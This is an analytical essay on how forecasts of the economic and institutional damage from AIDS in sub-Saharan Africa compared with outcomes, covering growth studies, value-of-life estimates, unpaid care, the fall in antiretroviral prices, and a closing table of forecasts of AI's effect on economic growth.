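Voters did not punish their governments for AIDS. In opinion surveys, people rarely named it among their main concerns. According to de Waal in The Cairo Review, AIDS did not decide elections even in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki denied that HIV caused AIDS and activists were well organised. Democracy and civil society groups grew stronger across the region during the worst years of the epidemic. De Waal attributes this mainly to foreign donors, who paid for AIDS programmes that emphasised human rights and gave citizens' groups a role.

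Researchers found more damage when they looked below the national level. Kondwani Chirambo and Justin Steyn studied twelve South African municipalities and found raised death rates among councillors aged 29 to 42, which threatened to leave some communities without a representative. Low-paid staff took more sick leave and got less done. Only one of 3,895 councillors was open about having HIV, and most of those surveyed thought disclosing it would ruin a political career. Chirambo and Steyn saw AIDS as one of several causes of poor local services.

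Hospitals were under heavy strain. Rosen and Simon report that HIV patients made up 54 percent of adult inpatients at a major Durban hospital in 2001. The Crisis Group cites UNAIDS evidence from Kenya that more patients without HIV were dying because crowded hospitals admitted them later.

### Why the larger institutions survived

Organisations were already used to replacing people. In Haacker's example, a company needs 100 trained workers and 10 percent quit every year. If the annual death rate rises from 0.25 to 3 percent, the company must train 12.7 workers a year instead of 10.2. Its training budget goes up by about a quarter, which is expensive, but the company keeps working. A large employer can also see the losses coming and hire in advance.

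A clinic with one nurse can't do this. At a death rate of 3 percent a year, she has about a one in four chance of dying within ten years, and the clinic has nobody to cover for her. This difference in size would explain why researchers found so much more harm in households, small firms and municipal councils than in national governments. That explanation is an inference from separate studies, since nobody in this literature tested it directly.

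The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. De Waal thinks that the American government would not have set up its large AIDS programme, PEPFAR, as an arm of foreign policy without the fear of failing states. But treatment cannot be the main reason that governments survived the early years of the epidemic, because few Africans were getting it when yearly deaths peaked in 2004. It may still have stopped governments from weakening later, particularly if institutions erode over decades.

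The state did not collapse even in Swaziland, the hardest case for the view that states are simply robust. The country is very small, weakly governed and economically dependent, and 26 percent of its adults had HIV in 2007. De Waal reported that its daily death rate had passed the level at which aid agencies declare an emergency. Tony Barnett, who reviewed the initiative's evidence on state failure, warned against treating such a small country as a model for larger ones.

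## What happened to output, and what harm did output miss?

Income per person in the countries with the most HIV grew about as fast as in the rest of Africa. This counts against the forecasts of ruin, but the statistical tests are too imprecise to distinguish a loss of several percent of income from no loss. GDP per person excludes the value of life. Economists who estimated that value put the loss in southern Africa at more than half of people's income.

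### Growth in the worst-hit countries

In a 2012 public lecture, *Twenty-first Century Threats*, Haacker compared African countries where life expectancy had fallen by ten years or more with the others, and saw no marked difference in the growth of GDP per person. He wrote in *Lessons from the global response to HIV/AIDS* (2016) that growth had not been noticeably lower in the countries with the highest prevalence. Some of them did slow down after 1990, but there were other plausible reasons. Zimbabwe's government pursued destructive economic policies, and Botswana's mining industry expanded more slowly. Even so, *The HIV/AIDS Challenge* (Fessenden, 2016), a review of Haacker's book on the subject, lists Botswana and Kenya among the badly hit countries that kept up high growth per person.

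National poverty rates did not rise in these countries either, although researchers had documented heavy losses in affected households. Haacker suggests that survivors may have recovered after a death, or that some people gained jobs as others fell ill. If people took the jobs of the sick, the poverty rate could stay the same even as the families in poverty changed. But Ahuja and colleagues found some sign that AIDS had increased malnutrition, and Fessenden reports that HIV has a stronger link with inequality than with poverty.

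Haacker thinks inequality explains why GDP barely changed. In Namibia in 2004, each mining employee added $71,500 to national output, 25 times as much as each farm employee. A 10 percent drop in output per head among 25 farm workers would reduce GDP only as much as the same drop for one miner. Treating a miner and his family costs very little compared with what he produces, so mining companies could afford to protect the most valuable part of the economy.

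The same inequality made the epidemic worse for the poor, who live by manual labour. In South Africa the richest tenth of households had 17 times the income of the poorest tenth but spent 232 times as much on private health insurance. Haacker admitted that the evidence on these social effects was sketchy.

### Testing the effect on income

Ahuja and colleagues compared countries by circumcision rate, as they did for literacy, to separate the effect of AIDS from other differences between countries. In 1980, average income was almost the same in African countries where fewer than a fifth of men were circumcised as in those where more than four fifths were. By 1997, about 17 percent of adults had HIV in the low-circumcision countries, compared with 3 percent in the high-circumcision ones. If AIDS did serious economic damage, the low-circumcision countries should have fallen behind.

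Countries with higher HIV prevalence fell behind in health but not in income. Each extra percentage point of prevalence in 1997 meant about 0.7 more deaths per 1,000 people a year by 2005, so the method could detect the epidemic's effect on deaths. The same extra point was associated with 0.3 percent higher income per person in 2005, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The range around the estimate matters more than the estimate because it includes both losses and gains. For 1995 to 2005 as a whole, Ahuja and colleagues calculated with 90 percent confidence that each percentage point of HIV prevalence changed income per person by between −1.2 and +1.9 percent. At Africa's average prevalence of just under 6 percent, AIDS could have made income in 2000 anywhere from 7 percent lower to 11 percent higher.

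For a country with 13 percent prevalence, the average among the high-HIV countries, simple multiplication gives a range from 16 percent lower to 25 percent higher. *Welfare Implications of HIV/AIDS*, a chapter by Crafts and Haacker in the IMF's 2004 book, reports that forecasts of South Africa's income per person in 2010 ranged from 8 percent lower (Arndt and Lewis) to 9 percent higher (ING Barings). Both forecasts fall within the test's range, so the test cannot show which was closer.

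In 2005, UNAIDS expected AIDS to reduce annual growth in African income per person by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Ahuja and colleagues could not reject a loss of 0.5 points, but they could reject the higher figures.

Cahu and Fall (2011), in *Accounting for the Effects of AIDS on Growth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, reached a more pessimistic result using yearly data on 46 countries from 1981 to 2007. They estimated that a one-point rise in prevalence lowers GDP per working-age adult by about 0.13 percent the following year and 2.75 percent in the long run. By their estimate, the average country would have lost about 8 percent by 2010 and would eventually lose 12 percent. Less schooling accounted for nearly half of the long-run loss and lower investment for about a third. They estimated that wars and civil conflicts had cost the average country 17 percent over the same thirty years.

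The long-run figure is an extrapolation. Most of one year's shortfall in income carries over into the next, so small yearly losses accumulate. In the version Cahu and Fall used for the calculation, each point of prevalence lowers income by 0.11 percent a year, and 4 percent of the accumulated shortfall disappears each year. The loss per point stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at 0.11 ÷ 0.04 = 2.75 percent.

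Cahu and Fall's estimate of the long-run loss is sensitive to how much of the shortfall carries over each year. In their other versions, the loss is about 4.7 percent if 3 percent of the shortfall disappears each year, and about 2.4 percent if 5 percent does. They acknowledged that the size of the effect was uncertain. The effect also vanished unless they adjusted for wars and for shocks that hit all countries in the same year. Those adjustments are sensible, but an effect that depends on them deserves less confidence.

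The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On Cahu and Fall's figures, ten years of prevalence one percentage point higher would lower income by only about 0.9 percent, which is within the range Ahuja and colleagues found. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the period either study observed. Other estimates lie in between. Ahuja and colleagues report that McDonald and Roberts estimated a loss of 0.59 percent of income per person for each percentage point of prevalence, and that Papageorgiou and Stoytcheva, using almost 90 countries, found a small but statistically significant loss.

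Mveyange, Skovsgaard and Lesner (2015), in *Does HIV/AIDS matter for economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa?*, studied 241 regions of 25 countries from 2003 to 2012. They compared regions within the same country, which removes differences in national policy. Because few African countries publish reliable regional output figures, they used the brightness of night lights in satellite images as a stand-in for output. To isolate the effect of HIV, they used historical circumcision customs and the travel time from Kinshasa, near where the epidemic began.

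The central estimate was that lights per person grew 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly for each extra point of HIV prevalence, with a 90 percent range from about 2.7 points slower to 0.4 points faster. This effect was statistically insignificant, which is easy to misread as no effect. Growth in lights doesn't translate directly into growth in income, but these figures are consistent with substantial harm.

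Circumcision and distance were also weak predictors of HIV. The F-statistic that economists use to check this should normally exceed 10, but it was 6.6, or 4.5 with all the adjustments. With those adjustments, the method did not even detect a significant effect on population growth, although AIDS had killed a great many people in the worst-hit regions.

### Why finding no effect proves little

Cahu and Fall attribute the volatility of African growth to wars, commodity prices and weather, and argue that only long series of data can reveal the effect of HIV. World prices of oil and metals rose steeply in the mid-2000s, when AIDS deaths were near their peak. Several of the worst-hit countries export minerals, so the boom could have hidden a loss from AIDS. Adjusting for each year's average growth does not solve this problem, because the boom helped mineral exporters more than their neighbours.

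Poor GDP data add to the uncertainty. Statistical offices have to estimate the output of small farms and street traders, often from old surveys, and illness disrupts these people's work the most. Random errors in the estimates widen the range of effects consistent with the data. If officials assume that small farms keep producing at the old rate, the loss doesn't appear in GDP.

Treatment also spread during the period Mveyange and colleagues studied, 2003 to 2012. The number of people on antiretroviral drugs in poorer countries rose from about 100,000 around 2004 to 6.6 million in 2010, and *The Lazarus drug* (Tompsett 2019) found that this expansion raised GDP per person. Mveyange and colleagues also measured growth from the date of each survey, so their results would not include income lost before 2003.

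Newer research examines how the economic effect of HIV depends on access to drugs. Bidzha, Ngepah and Greyling (2024), in *The impact of antiretroviral treatment*, studied South Africa's nine provinces from 1995 to 2019. They found that HIV lowered GDP per person and that treatment offset the damage by making workers more productive. Nine provinces are a small sample, and provinces that expanded treatment quickly may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a study that combines years with and without treatment could find little effect even if untreated AIDS harmed the economy.

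The last difficulty is that lost schooling takes decades to affect output. Children who missed school around 2000 began to reach their most productive years only in the 2020s, after the main studies ended. Manuelli (2015) built a model in which disease affects what parents invest in young children and how much training people get. He estimated that less transmission and longer lives for people with HIV could have substantial long-run effects on output per worker. This result comes from a simulation, so it shows only that a delayed loss is possible.

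The table compares the main forecasts of income per person with what is now known. Some of the verdicts depend on whether a forecast's assumptions held.

| Forecast | Horizon | Condition | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over: about 5% lower in the average African country | 2025 | Families and governments save less to pay for care | Between 7% lower and 11% higher in 2000 | Plausible, but too small to test |
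| Arndt and Lewis: 8% lower in South Africa | 2010 | Government borrows to pay for care; productivity growth slows | Within the measured range for badly hit countries | Not ruled out |
| ING Barings: 9% higher in South Africa | 2010 | Demand per head rises and unemployment falls | Within the same range | Not ruled out, but no sign of such a gain |
| Young: higher in South Africa for about 50 years | 2050 | No spread of treatment; births fall by a third at 25% prevalence | Treatment spread; uninfected women had about as many children as before | Gain probably close to zero |
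| Bell and colleagues: collapse in South Africa | 2080 | Death rates stay at their forecast peak; nobody intervenes | Deaths fell; schooling fell much less than in the model | Condition failed, and the response was too strong |
| Azomahou and colleagues: growth loss in South Africa at least doubles | 2020–2030 | Life expectancy keeps falling | Life expectancy recovered | Condition failed |

The forecasts of a near-neutral effect held up best, though mostly because they predicted changes too small to detect. The forecasts of collapse were conditional projections, and nobody can fully test them because treatment arrived.

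### Putting a value on lost years of life

GDP per person can stay the same when a worker dies. To count the death as a loss, economists look at how much money people accept in exchange for small risks of dying. Suppose workers in a dangerous job face an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year and earn 10 percent more than people in similar safe jobs. Each year, a thousand of these workers together earn an extra 100 years' worth of income, and on average one more of them dies. Economists would put the value of a statistical life at 100 times annual income. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and is not the price of any particular person's life.

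Suppose an epidemic causes one extra death a year in a town of 100 people who each earn $1,000. At 100 times annual income, each life is worth $100,000, so the yearly loss equals the whole town's annual income. GDP per person stays at $1,000.

This linear method works for small risks but overstates large ones. Two extra deaths a year would cost the town twice its income, and people cannot give up more than they have. Someone who has already given up half their income to avoid a risk will pay less to avoid the next one, because they need the remaining money more. Crafts and Haacker therefore add up the loss in small steps, each in proportion to the income that is left. Their formula is

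share of income left = (life expectancy with AIDS ÷ life expectancy without AIDS)^(V ÷ L)

Here V is the value of a life in years of income, and L is life expectancy without AIDS. In the town, suppose people faced a 2 percent risk of dying each year before the epidemic, which gives an average of 50 more years of life. One extra death per 100 people raises the risk to 3 percent and cuts the average to 33 years, about two thirds of what it was. With V at 100, the exponent is 100 ÷ 50 = 2, and two thirds squared is 0.44. The epidemic is then as bad as losing 56 percent of income, compared with 100 percent under the linear method.

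Crafts and Haacker set V at 136.7, based on a review of 68 studies in 13 countries. A South African born in 2004 could expect to live 44.1 years instead of 66.7, which they calculated was equivalent to losing 58 percent of income. The loss was larger for adults, because they had already survived childhood and were close to the years of highest risk from AIDS. The table gives their estimates for 2004, averaged over all ages. The lower figure in each range counts every future year of life equally, and the higher one gives distant years less weight.

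| Country | HIV prevalence, ages 15–49 | Life expectancy lost | Equivalent loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 37.3% | 41.5 years | 89–93% |
| South Africa | 21.5% | 22.6 years | 70–77% |
| Zambia | 16.5% | 16.8 years | 69–75% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 7.0% | 7.3 years | 37–44% |
| Ethiopia | 4.4% | 4.4 years | 25–30% |
| Vietnam | 0.4% | 0.5 years | 2–3% |

These numbers are very uncertain. Nobody had measured the value of a statistical life in sub-Saharan Africa, so Crafts and Haacker extrapolated from richer countries, where the risks were also much smaller. Researchers disagree about how quickly this value falls as income falls. For a country with an income of $1,000 per person, the published estimates imply values from $25,500 to $733,600. Crafts and Haacker used $137,000.

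In a rough calculation with the lowest of those values and South Africa's fall in life expectancy, the formula gives a loss of about 15 percent of income for a newborn, instead of 58 percent. Even 15 percent is almost twice the loss of income per person that Arndt and Lewis forecast.

Demographers later revised the number of deaths downwards, too. In his 2012 lecture, Haacker put the loss of life expectancy at 13 years in South Africa and 17 in Zimbabwe, and the cost at about half of GDP and two thirds of GDP respectively. He acknowledged that such costs looked "shockingly or even implausibly high". But even much smaller figures would exceed any effect on output that economists have detected.

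Economists already had the tools for this kind of accounting when many of the forecasts came out. *Health, Wealth, and Welfare* (2004), an article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, argued that GDP per person understated the losses from AIDS and recommended "full income", which also counts the value of changes in mortality. *The Effect of the AIDS Epidemic on Economic Welfare in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Jamison, Sachs and Wang, 2001) had applied the same idea to the decades before the epidemic. It calculated that counting the nine-year rise in African life expectancy between 1960 and 1990 would add 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points a year to the growth of living standards. AIDS then reversed much of that rise in the worst-hit countries.

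The United Nations' human development index combines income, education and life expectancy in one score. The weight given to life expectancy is arbitrary, but the index requires no assumption about what people would pay to stay alive. Haacker notes that Swaziland's score was about the same as China's in 1980. By the time of his lecture, it had fallen to the level of Pakistan, which had half Swaziland's GDP per person, and Nepal, which had a fifth.

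### Unpaid care

People with AIDS were often ill for months or years before they died, and relatives, mostly women, did much of the nursing. GDP includes a hospital nurse's wages but not the work of a wife who nurses her husband at home. If a crowded hospital sends him home to die, measured output may fall slightly because the hospital provides less care, even though she is doing more. If she gives up a paid job to look after him, GDP falls by what she used to earn, and the care she provides does not offset the loss.

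*Bias, Not Error* (2008), an article on how economists modelled AIDS, argues that leaving out care and household work was part of a consistent bias against counting what women do. Two of the models mentioned the time workers lost to caring for relatives but gave no detail. Others included children leaving school to earn money, but not daughters leaving to look after a parent or run the household. Leaving this work out of a model amounts to assuming that women can always do more of it without giving anything up.

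The value of unpaid household work could be large compared with the effects the forecasters were arguing about. *Bias, Not Error* cites estimates of between 11 and 55 percent of GDP in South Africa and 21 percent in Zambia. The South African range is wide because the estimate depends on the wage economists assign to each hour. Even a specialist's wage may undervalue the work, since jobs such as nursing and cleaning pay badly partly because women do them.

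Suppose that AIDS increased unpaid household work in Zambia by a tenth, a figure invented for illustration. The extra work would be worth about 2 percent of GDP, while income per person fell by half a percent in Haacker's closed-economy example. A forecast could therefore be right about income per person and still miss a harm several times larger than the change it predicted.

Women also died younger than men. In South Africa in 2004, the yearly death rate for women peaked at 4.5 percent at ages 30 to 34, while men's reached 3.5 percent in their early forties. The epidemic killed many of the people who would otherwise have nursed the sick and raised orphans. Crafts and Haacker's estimates include the years of life these women lost, but not the care they would have given or the extra work that fell to surviving women.

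## Why did the forecasts miss cheap treatment?

The forecasters knew about antiretroviral therapy, but nearly all left its spread out of their main projections. In 2000 the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, roughly nine times the average income in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2006 they cost about $150, and foreign donors were paying for a fast-growing number of Africans to take them. Several projections also started from overestimates of HIV prevalence, so they would have been too pessimistic even if the drugs had stayed expensive.

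### How the price fell

HIV mutates so fast that it soon becomes resistant to any single drug. In 1996 researchers established that taking several drugs together makes resistance much less likely, and the three-drug combination that became standard cut deaths by up to 80 percent in rich countries. The table lists the price of the drugs alone, from Tompsett and from the economist Justin Sandefur's 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk.

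| Year | Price per patient per year |
|---|---|
| 1997 | about $20,000 |
| 2000 | more than $10,000 |
| End of 2001 | less than $1,000 |
| 2003 | as little as $300 |
| 2006 | $150 |

The steepest drop in price took about a year. Indian companies had begun to make generic (unbranded) versions of the drugs, and the big drug companies sued the South African government for allowing them. The big companies dropped the lawsuit and cut their prices to compete after the Clinton administration decided to ignore patent violations by sub-Saharan African countries that were treating their own citizens. The price depended on politics as much as on manufacturing, because a World Trade Organization agreement had required members since 1995 to enforce drug patents for at least 20 years. In Asterisk, Sandefur gives most of the credit to activists, policymakers and manufacturers in India, Brazil and Thailand,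 and writes that economists were mostly marginal.

The main new funders of drugs and clinics were the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from many governments, and PEPFAR, for which President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years in January 2003. PEPFAR switched to generics only in 2006, under pressure from the Clinton Foundation and others. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Renouncing to Universal Access to Antiretroviral Treatment* (Ventelou, Arrighi and colleagues, 2012) reports that yearly funding for HIV programmes worldwide rose from $1.4 billion in 2000 to $15.6 billion in 2009. Treatment also got simpler. Patients originally took 10 to 15 pills a day, and by 2003 manufacturers had combined the drugs into as few as two.

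In lower-income countries, 30,000 people were on treatment in 2001, more than 5 million at the end of 2009 and 14.9 million at the end of 2014. Some countries expanded treatment much faster than others. Kenya and the Central African Republic both had an HIV prevalence of about 9 percent in 2001, but by 2014 Kenya was treating 55 percent of people with HIV and the Central African Republic 18 percent.

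### What the forecasters assumed

Most forecasts from the 1990s are easy to excuse. No effective treatment existed when Over and Cuddington wrote, and Arndt and Lewis published in 2000, just before the price of treatment fell. Later forecasters had less excuse, because the price had already dropped by a factor of ten by the end of 2001.

Young noted that only 1,500 South Africans were getting free treatment from the state by March 2004. About 5.3 million South Africans had HIV, so the state was treating roughly 3 in every 10,000 of them. His assumption of no treatment was almost exactly right for early 2004, but he applied it to the next fifty years.

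Epstein's conditional projections, published in 2004, also left treatment out, although the Census Bureau's software could include it. Her tables covered the 15 countries where PEPFAR was concentrating its money, so the no-treatment condition was already failing in those countries. In *The AIDS Pandemic in the 21st Century*, Stanecki (2004) presented an earlier set of Census Bureau projections and warned that most of the 40 million people living with HIV would die within about ten years, "barring some major breakthrough". Drugs that could prevent those deaths already existed, but cheaper versions were needed.

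Forecasters could have made their projections much better with a rough allowance for treatment. In *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, Godwin and Raftery (2016) fitted a standard model of women's life expectancy to data up to 2005 and compared its projections for 2010 to 2015 with UN estimates for 29 countries with widespread HIV. When they ignored HIV and treatment, the projections missed by 5.0 years on average. Adding one variable, the change in the share of the population that has HIV and is not being treated, cut the average error to 2.4 years. But they used UNAIDS's figures for how many people got treatment, which a forecaster in 2003 would have had to guess.

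### What treatment did for income

The sudden fall in price gave economists a way to measure the effect of treatment. Tompsett used yearly data on 90 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2014. In the 1990s, growth in GDP per person fell in countries with a lot of HIV relative to other countries, but this trend reversed after 2001. She tested each year from 1996 to 2006 as the turning point, and the best fit was 2000 for the whole sample and 2001 for sub-Saharan Africa.

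A well-run country might both expand treatment and grow faster for unrelated reasons, so she used each country's predicted treatment instead of its actual treatment. She based the prediction on the country's HIV prevalence in 2001 and the share of patients getting drugs across all poorer countries. If that share were 40 percent, Kenya and the Central African Republic, each with 9 percent prevalence, would both get a prediction of 3.6 percent of their people on treatment, even though Kenya treated about 5 percent and the Central African Republic under 2. The prediction leaves out how well each government did and keeps only the effect of the worldwide fall in price and the growth in funding.

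Tompsett found that treating an extra 1 percent of a country's population raised growth in GDP per person by 1.4 percentage points, with a 90 percent range from about 0.2 to 2.5. She thought the effect lasted around four years, which would make people 5.6 percent richer in total, with a range of 1 to 10 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa the gain in a single year was about $14 a head, while treating that 1 percent cost about $9.40 a head. Growth in the region averaged 0.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2001 and 2.1 percent from 2002 to 2014. She estimated that without the drugs, growth in the later period would have averaged 1.4 percent.

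If the central estimate applied to every additional patient, a country treating 10 percent of its people would end up more than 50 percent richer, which is hard to believe. Tompsett expected the gains to shrink as clinics moved on from the sickest patients to people who still felt well. She also acknowledged that AIDS deaths would probably have peaked in the mid-2000s without the drugs, in which case some of the recovery would have happened anyway. When she allowed for differing trends within each region, the estimate got larger but was no longer statistically significant.

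She could account directly for only about half of the four-year gain of $56 a head. Foreign aid for treatment would add at most $9 and patients returning to work at most $21. The rest would have to come from indirect effects, such as relatives no longer having to nurse the sick. Even the low end of her range implies that untreated AIDS was making people poorer in the short run, which counts against the forecasts of an immediate gain from the epidemic. She left the long-run effect open because population growth could eventually cancel the benefit of treatment.

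### Were economists wrong to call treatment poor value?

While some economists forecast the effect of AIDS on GDP, others ranked health programmes by the cost of saving a year of healthy life, to work out how donors should spend their money. A 2002 review in *The Lancet* put that cost at about $1 for safer blood transfusions and condoms, and several hundred dollars for ART. In a 2006 World Bank ranking of 60 programmes against major diseases, ART came 45th. The economist Emily Oster wrote in *Forbes* in 2005 that "treating HIV doesn't pay", meaning that donors would save more lives by spending the same money on prevention.

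Sandefur argued in *How Economists got Africa's AIDS Epidemic Wrong* (Center for Global Development, 2023) that these economists had made an analytical mistake by treating both drug prices and the aid budget as fixed. His colleagues replied in *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?*, also published by the center, that he was blaming the method for a problem with its inputs. They wrote that analysts can and should include falling prices, both for ART and for competing interventions. Over the same period, the price of pneumococcal vaccines fell by 43 percent and that of hepatitis C treatment by 90 percent. They added that nobody had counted on the price of ART falling when they chose it, so "the world just got lucky".

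The wrong drug price explains less of the mistake than it seems to, because drugs are only part of the cost of treatment. Ventelou and colleagues put the yearly cost of treating a patient with the basic drugs at $473, made up of $210 for drugs, $191 for laboratory tests and $72 for running the clinic. At a drug price of $1,000, the total would have been $1,263, so a drop of almost four fifths in the drug price cuts the total cost by less than two thirds. Even if treatment had become ten times cheaper overall, each year of healthy life gained through it would still have cost tens of dollars, compared with $1 through condoms and safe blood.

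Allowing for falling prices can also lead to bad advice. Sandefur reposted *How economists got Africa's AIDS epidemic wrong* on a forum for people interested in effective charity. One reader had taken a course in which the modelling software held the price of ART constant by default. When he put falling prices into his model of Chad, delaying treatment and paying for other things first looked better. That might suit Chad, but if every country waited, manufacturers would have fewer orders and less reason to cut prices.

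Assuming a fixed budget was a more serious error, at least as a description of American politics. Bush's staff told PEPFAR's designers to start with a health target and work out the cost afterwards. Of the $15 billion, $10 billion was new money. The reply points out that the other $5 billion could have gone to other aid, and that nobody can know whether a different programme would also have attracted new money. Sandefur answered on the forum by discounting the alternatives. If Congress had a 10 percent chance of funding a rival programme, and the programme had a 25 percent chance of working on a large scale, its expected benefit would be a fortieth of what it would be if both were certain.

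But on *The Lancet*'s figures prevention was several hundred times cheaper than treatment, so it would have ranked first even after that discount. The ranking left out how much money could be spent on the cheap options. At $1 per year of healthy life, $15 billion would buy 15 billion years. The 44 million people who have died of AIDS lost fewer than 2 billion years in total, assuming forty years each. A donor with that much money would run out of unsafe transfusions to prevent and would soon have to pay for something more expensive, quite possibly ART. The low cost of prevention was a good reason to fund it first but a poor reason to reject treatment.

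Some of the cheap options also didn't work. Oster calculated in a 2005 paper that treating other sexually transmitted infections would prevent HIV at about $3.67 per year of life saved. She relied on a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, in which new HIV infections fell by 40 percent. According to Asterisk, a 2019 review of nine such trials found that only the one in Mwanza had succeeded. Oster explained why she discounted one unsuccessful trial in Uganda, but she did not mention three others, from Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda and Kenya, published between 2001 and 2004. Mead Over, who by then was working with Sandefur, suggested that the trials might have hidden a real benefit, because researchers also had to give the comparison groups advice on prevention. That is a reason to doubt the trials' negative results, but it doesn't support a figure as precise as $3.67.

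Economists also left out most of the effect of treatment on the spread of the virus. People taking the drugs hardly ever pass HIV on, but researchers did not firmly establish this until the early 2010s, so it is unfair to blame economists writing in 2002 or 2005 for the omission. They were right to compare what each option would achieve for the money and to start from the price at the time. But by 2005 they should have known that the price was falling fast and that the evidence for their favourite alternative was thin.

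### Errors that treatment does not explain

In 2007 UNAIDS cut its estimate of the number of people living with HIV from 39.5 million to 33.2 million, mainly because it had better data, especially from India. The Census Bureau made its projections before that correction. The table compares those projections with later censuses.

| | Botswana | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in 2010, projected with AIDS | 26.7 years | 36.5 years |
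| Life expectancy in 2010, projected without AIDS | 74.4 years | 68.4 years |
| Population growth in 2010, projected with AIDS | −2.1% | −1.4% |
| Average yearly growth between the 2001 and 2011 censuses | 1.9% | about 1.5% |

After the 2011 census, statisticians raised their estimate of life expectancy in Botswana to 54.5 years, about twice the projection. Stanecki projected that AIDS would cut South African life expectancy in 2010 by 32 years, but in a 2012 lecture Haacker put the loss at 13 years.

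Treatment spread quickly in Botswana and must explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain the projection's low starting point. Stanecki estimated that Botswana's population was already shrinking by 0.2 percent a year in 2002, when hardly anyone there was on treatment. If that were right, growth would have had to climb steadily to about 4 percent by the end of the decade to average 1.9 percent, and 4 percent is about twice the rate she projected for a Botswana without AIDS. Immigration or an undercount in 2001 could account for some of the difference, but she most likely overestimated deaths from the start. She used an adult prevalence of 39 percent for 2001. Godwin and Raftery give 24.3 percent for 2010 to 2015, even though the drugs were by then keeping many infected people alive, which raises prevalence.

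Godwin and Raftery also report that Botswana's life expectancy recovered by nearly 20 years within about five years, and they credit the drugs. They compare figures from two editions of the UN's estimates, so part of the increase may be a correction to the older figure.

Forecasters were sometimes too optimistic. Stanecki recalls that most experts never expected prevalence to get as high as it did in southern Africa. People who had been surprised by the speed of the epidemic may have been slow to doubt high numbers afterwards, though this is a guess.

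### Did the warnings help to bring about the response?

A projection can prompt the action that makes it wrong. For example, a government might read a projection of how many people will die if nobody acts, and pay for treatment that saves some of them. Comparing the projection with the death toll would then make the forecaster's good work look bad. To credit a forecast with saving lives, we need evidence that the warning reached the people who acted and that they would have done less without it.

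The warnings reached Washington. The National Intelligence Council issued one in January 2000, and that July USAID, the American government's aid agency, publicised projections that life expectancy in many southern African countries would fall to near 30 by 2010. De Waal believes that fear of failing states was essential to PEPFAR's place in American foreign policy.

Some of the people who planned PEPFAR gave a different account of what persuaded the White House when the scientist Harold Varmus interviewed them for a lecture in 2013. They cited evidence from places such as Uganda and Haiti that doctors could deliver the drugs at reasonable cost, and the sight of dying patients recovering. Sandefur adds that PEPFAR's advocates argued for it on moral grounds. Both accounts could be true if the death projections made AIDS a priority and the doctors' evidence shaped the response, but the economic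 forecasts have no clear place in either.

Dire forecasts did not always lead governments to provide treatment quickly. The Census Bureau projected that by 2010 South Africa's population would be shrinking faster than that of any other country in its tables except Botswana, yet the South African government was treating almost nobody in early 2004. The fall in drug prices in 2001 also owed more to generic manufacturers and lawsuits than to forecasts. The warnings probably sped up the American response, and through it part of the spread of treatment, but nobody has measured by how much. The errors in HIV prevalence would have occurred whatever governments did.

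### The aid cuts

Forecasters now face the opposite problem, because millions of people depend on treatment that donors may stop paying for. Ventelou and colleagues, a team that included UNAIDS staff, modelled a similar threat after the financial crisis of 2008, when PEPFAR's budget had almost stopped growing. They compared freezing the number of people on treatment with treating everyone who needed it in Cameroon, Tanzania and Swaziland. They assumed that workers with untreated symptoms missed 25 percent of their work and treated workers missed 5 percent. They projected that treating everyone would more than pay for itself in Swaziland and Cameroon, and that in Tanzania the gain in output would cover 70 percent of the cost by 2034. They held drug prices constant, which they acknowledged probably overstated the cost. The freeze did not happen, and the number of people on treatment almost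 tripled between 2009 and 2014.

In January 2025 the American government froze foreign aid, and later that year it closed USAID. UNAIDS warned that if American money for HIV programmes disappeared permanently, about 4 million more people would die of AIDS by 2029 and about 6 million more would catch HIV. Like Epstein's projection, this one is conditional, and its condition has been only partly met. The government exempted some HIV treatment from the freeze, and in July 2025 the Senate removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cuts. Senators had heard the warnings, but it is as hard to establish whether the numbers changed any votes as it was in 2003.

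UNAIDS estimates about 60,000 fewer deaths for 2025 than for 2024. This drop does not refute the projection, because people who stop taking the drugs may survive for years, and someone who caught HIV in 2025 because a prevention programme closed would probably die in the mid-2030s without treatment. The cuts also ended American funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the main sources researchers used to correct the inflated estimates of the early 2000s, so an error in the new figures could take longer to find.

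## What do today's forecasts of AI's economic effect assume?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth are much further apart than the AIDS forecasts were. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen of them, published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points of added growth a year, and the highest is 30. After ten years at the lowest rate, the economy would be less than 1 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. At the highest, it would be more than ten times as large.

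Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes the most cautious forecast. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, run by the University of Pennsylvania, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast slightly larger gains. The forecasts from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and, higher still, from the bank Goldman Sachs are closer to the effect of electricity or the personal computer. The two highest forecasts are from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

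| Forecast | Added growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | AI takes over under 5% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points | More jobs exposed, and savings that grow over time |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points | Savings in one industry lower costs in others |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 points | Acemoglu's method with other evidence, or a repeat of past technology booms |
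| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | Most businesses adopt AI, which could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 points | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 points | Computing power keeps growing and automates most tasks |

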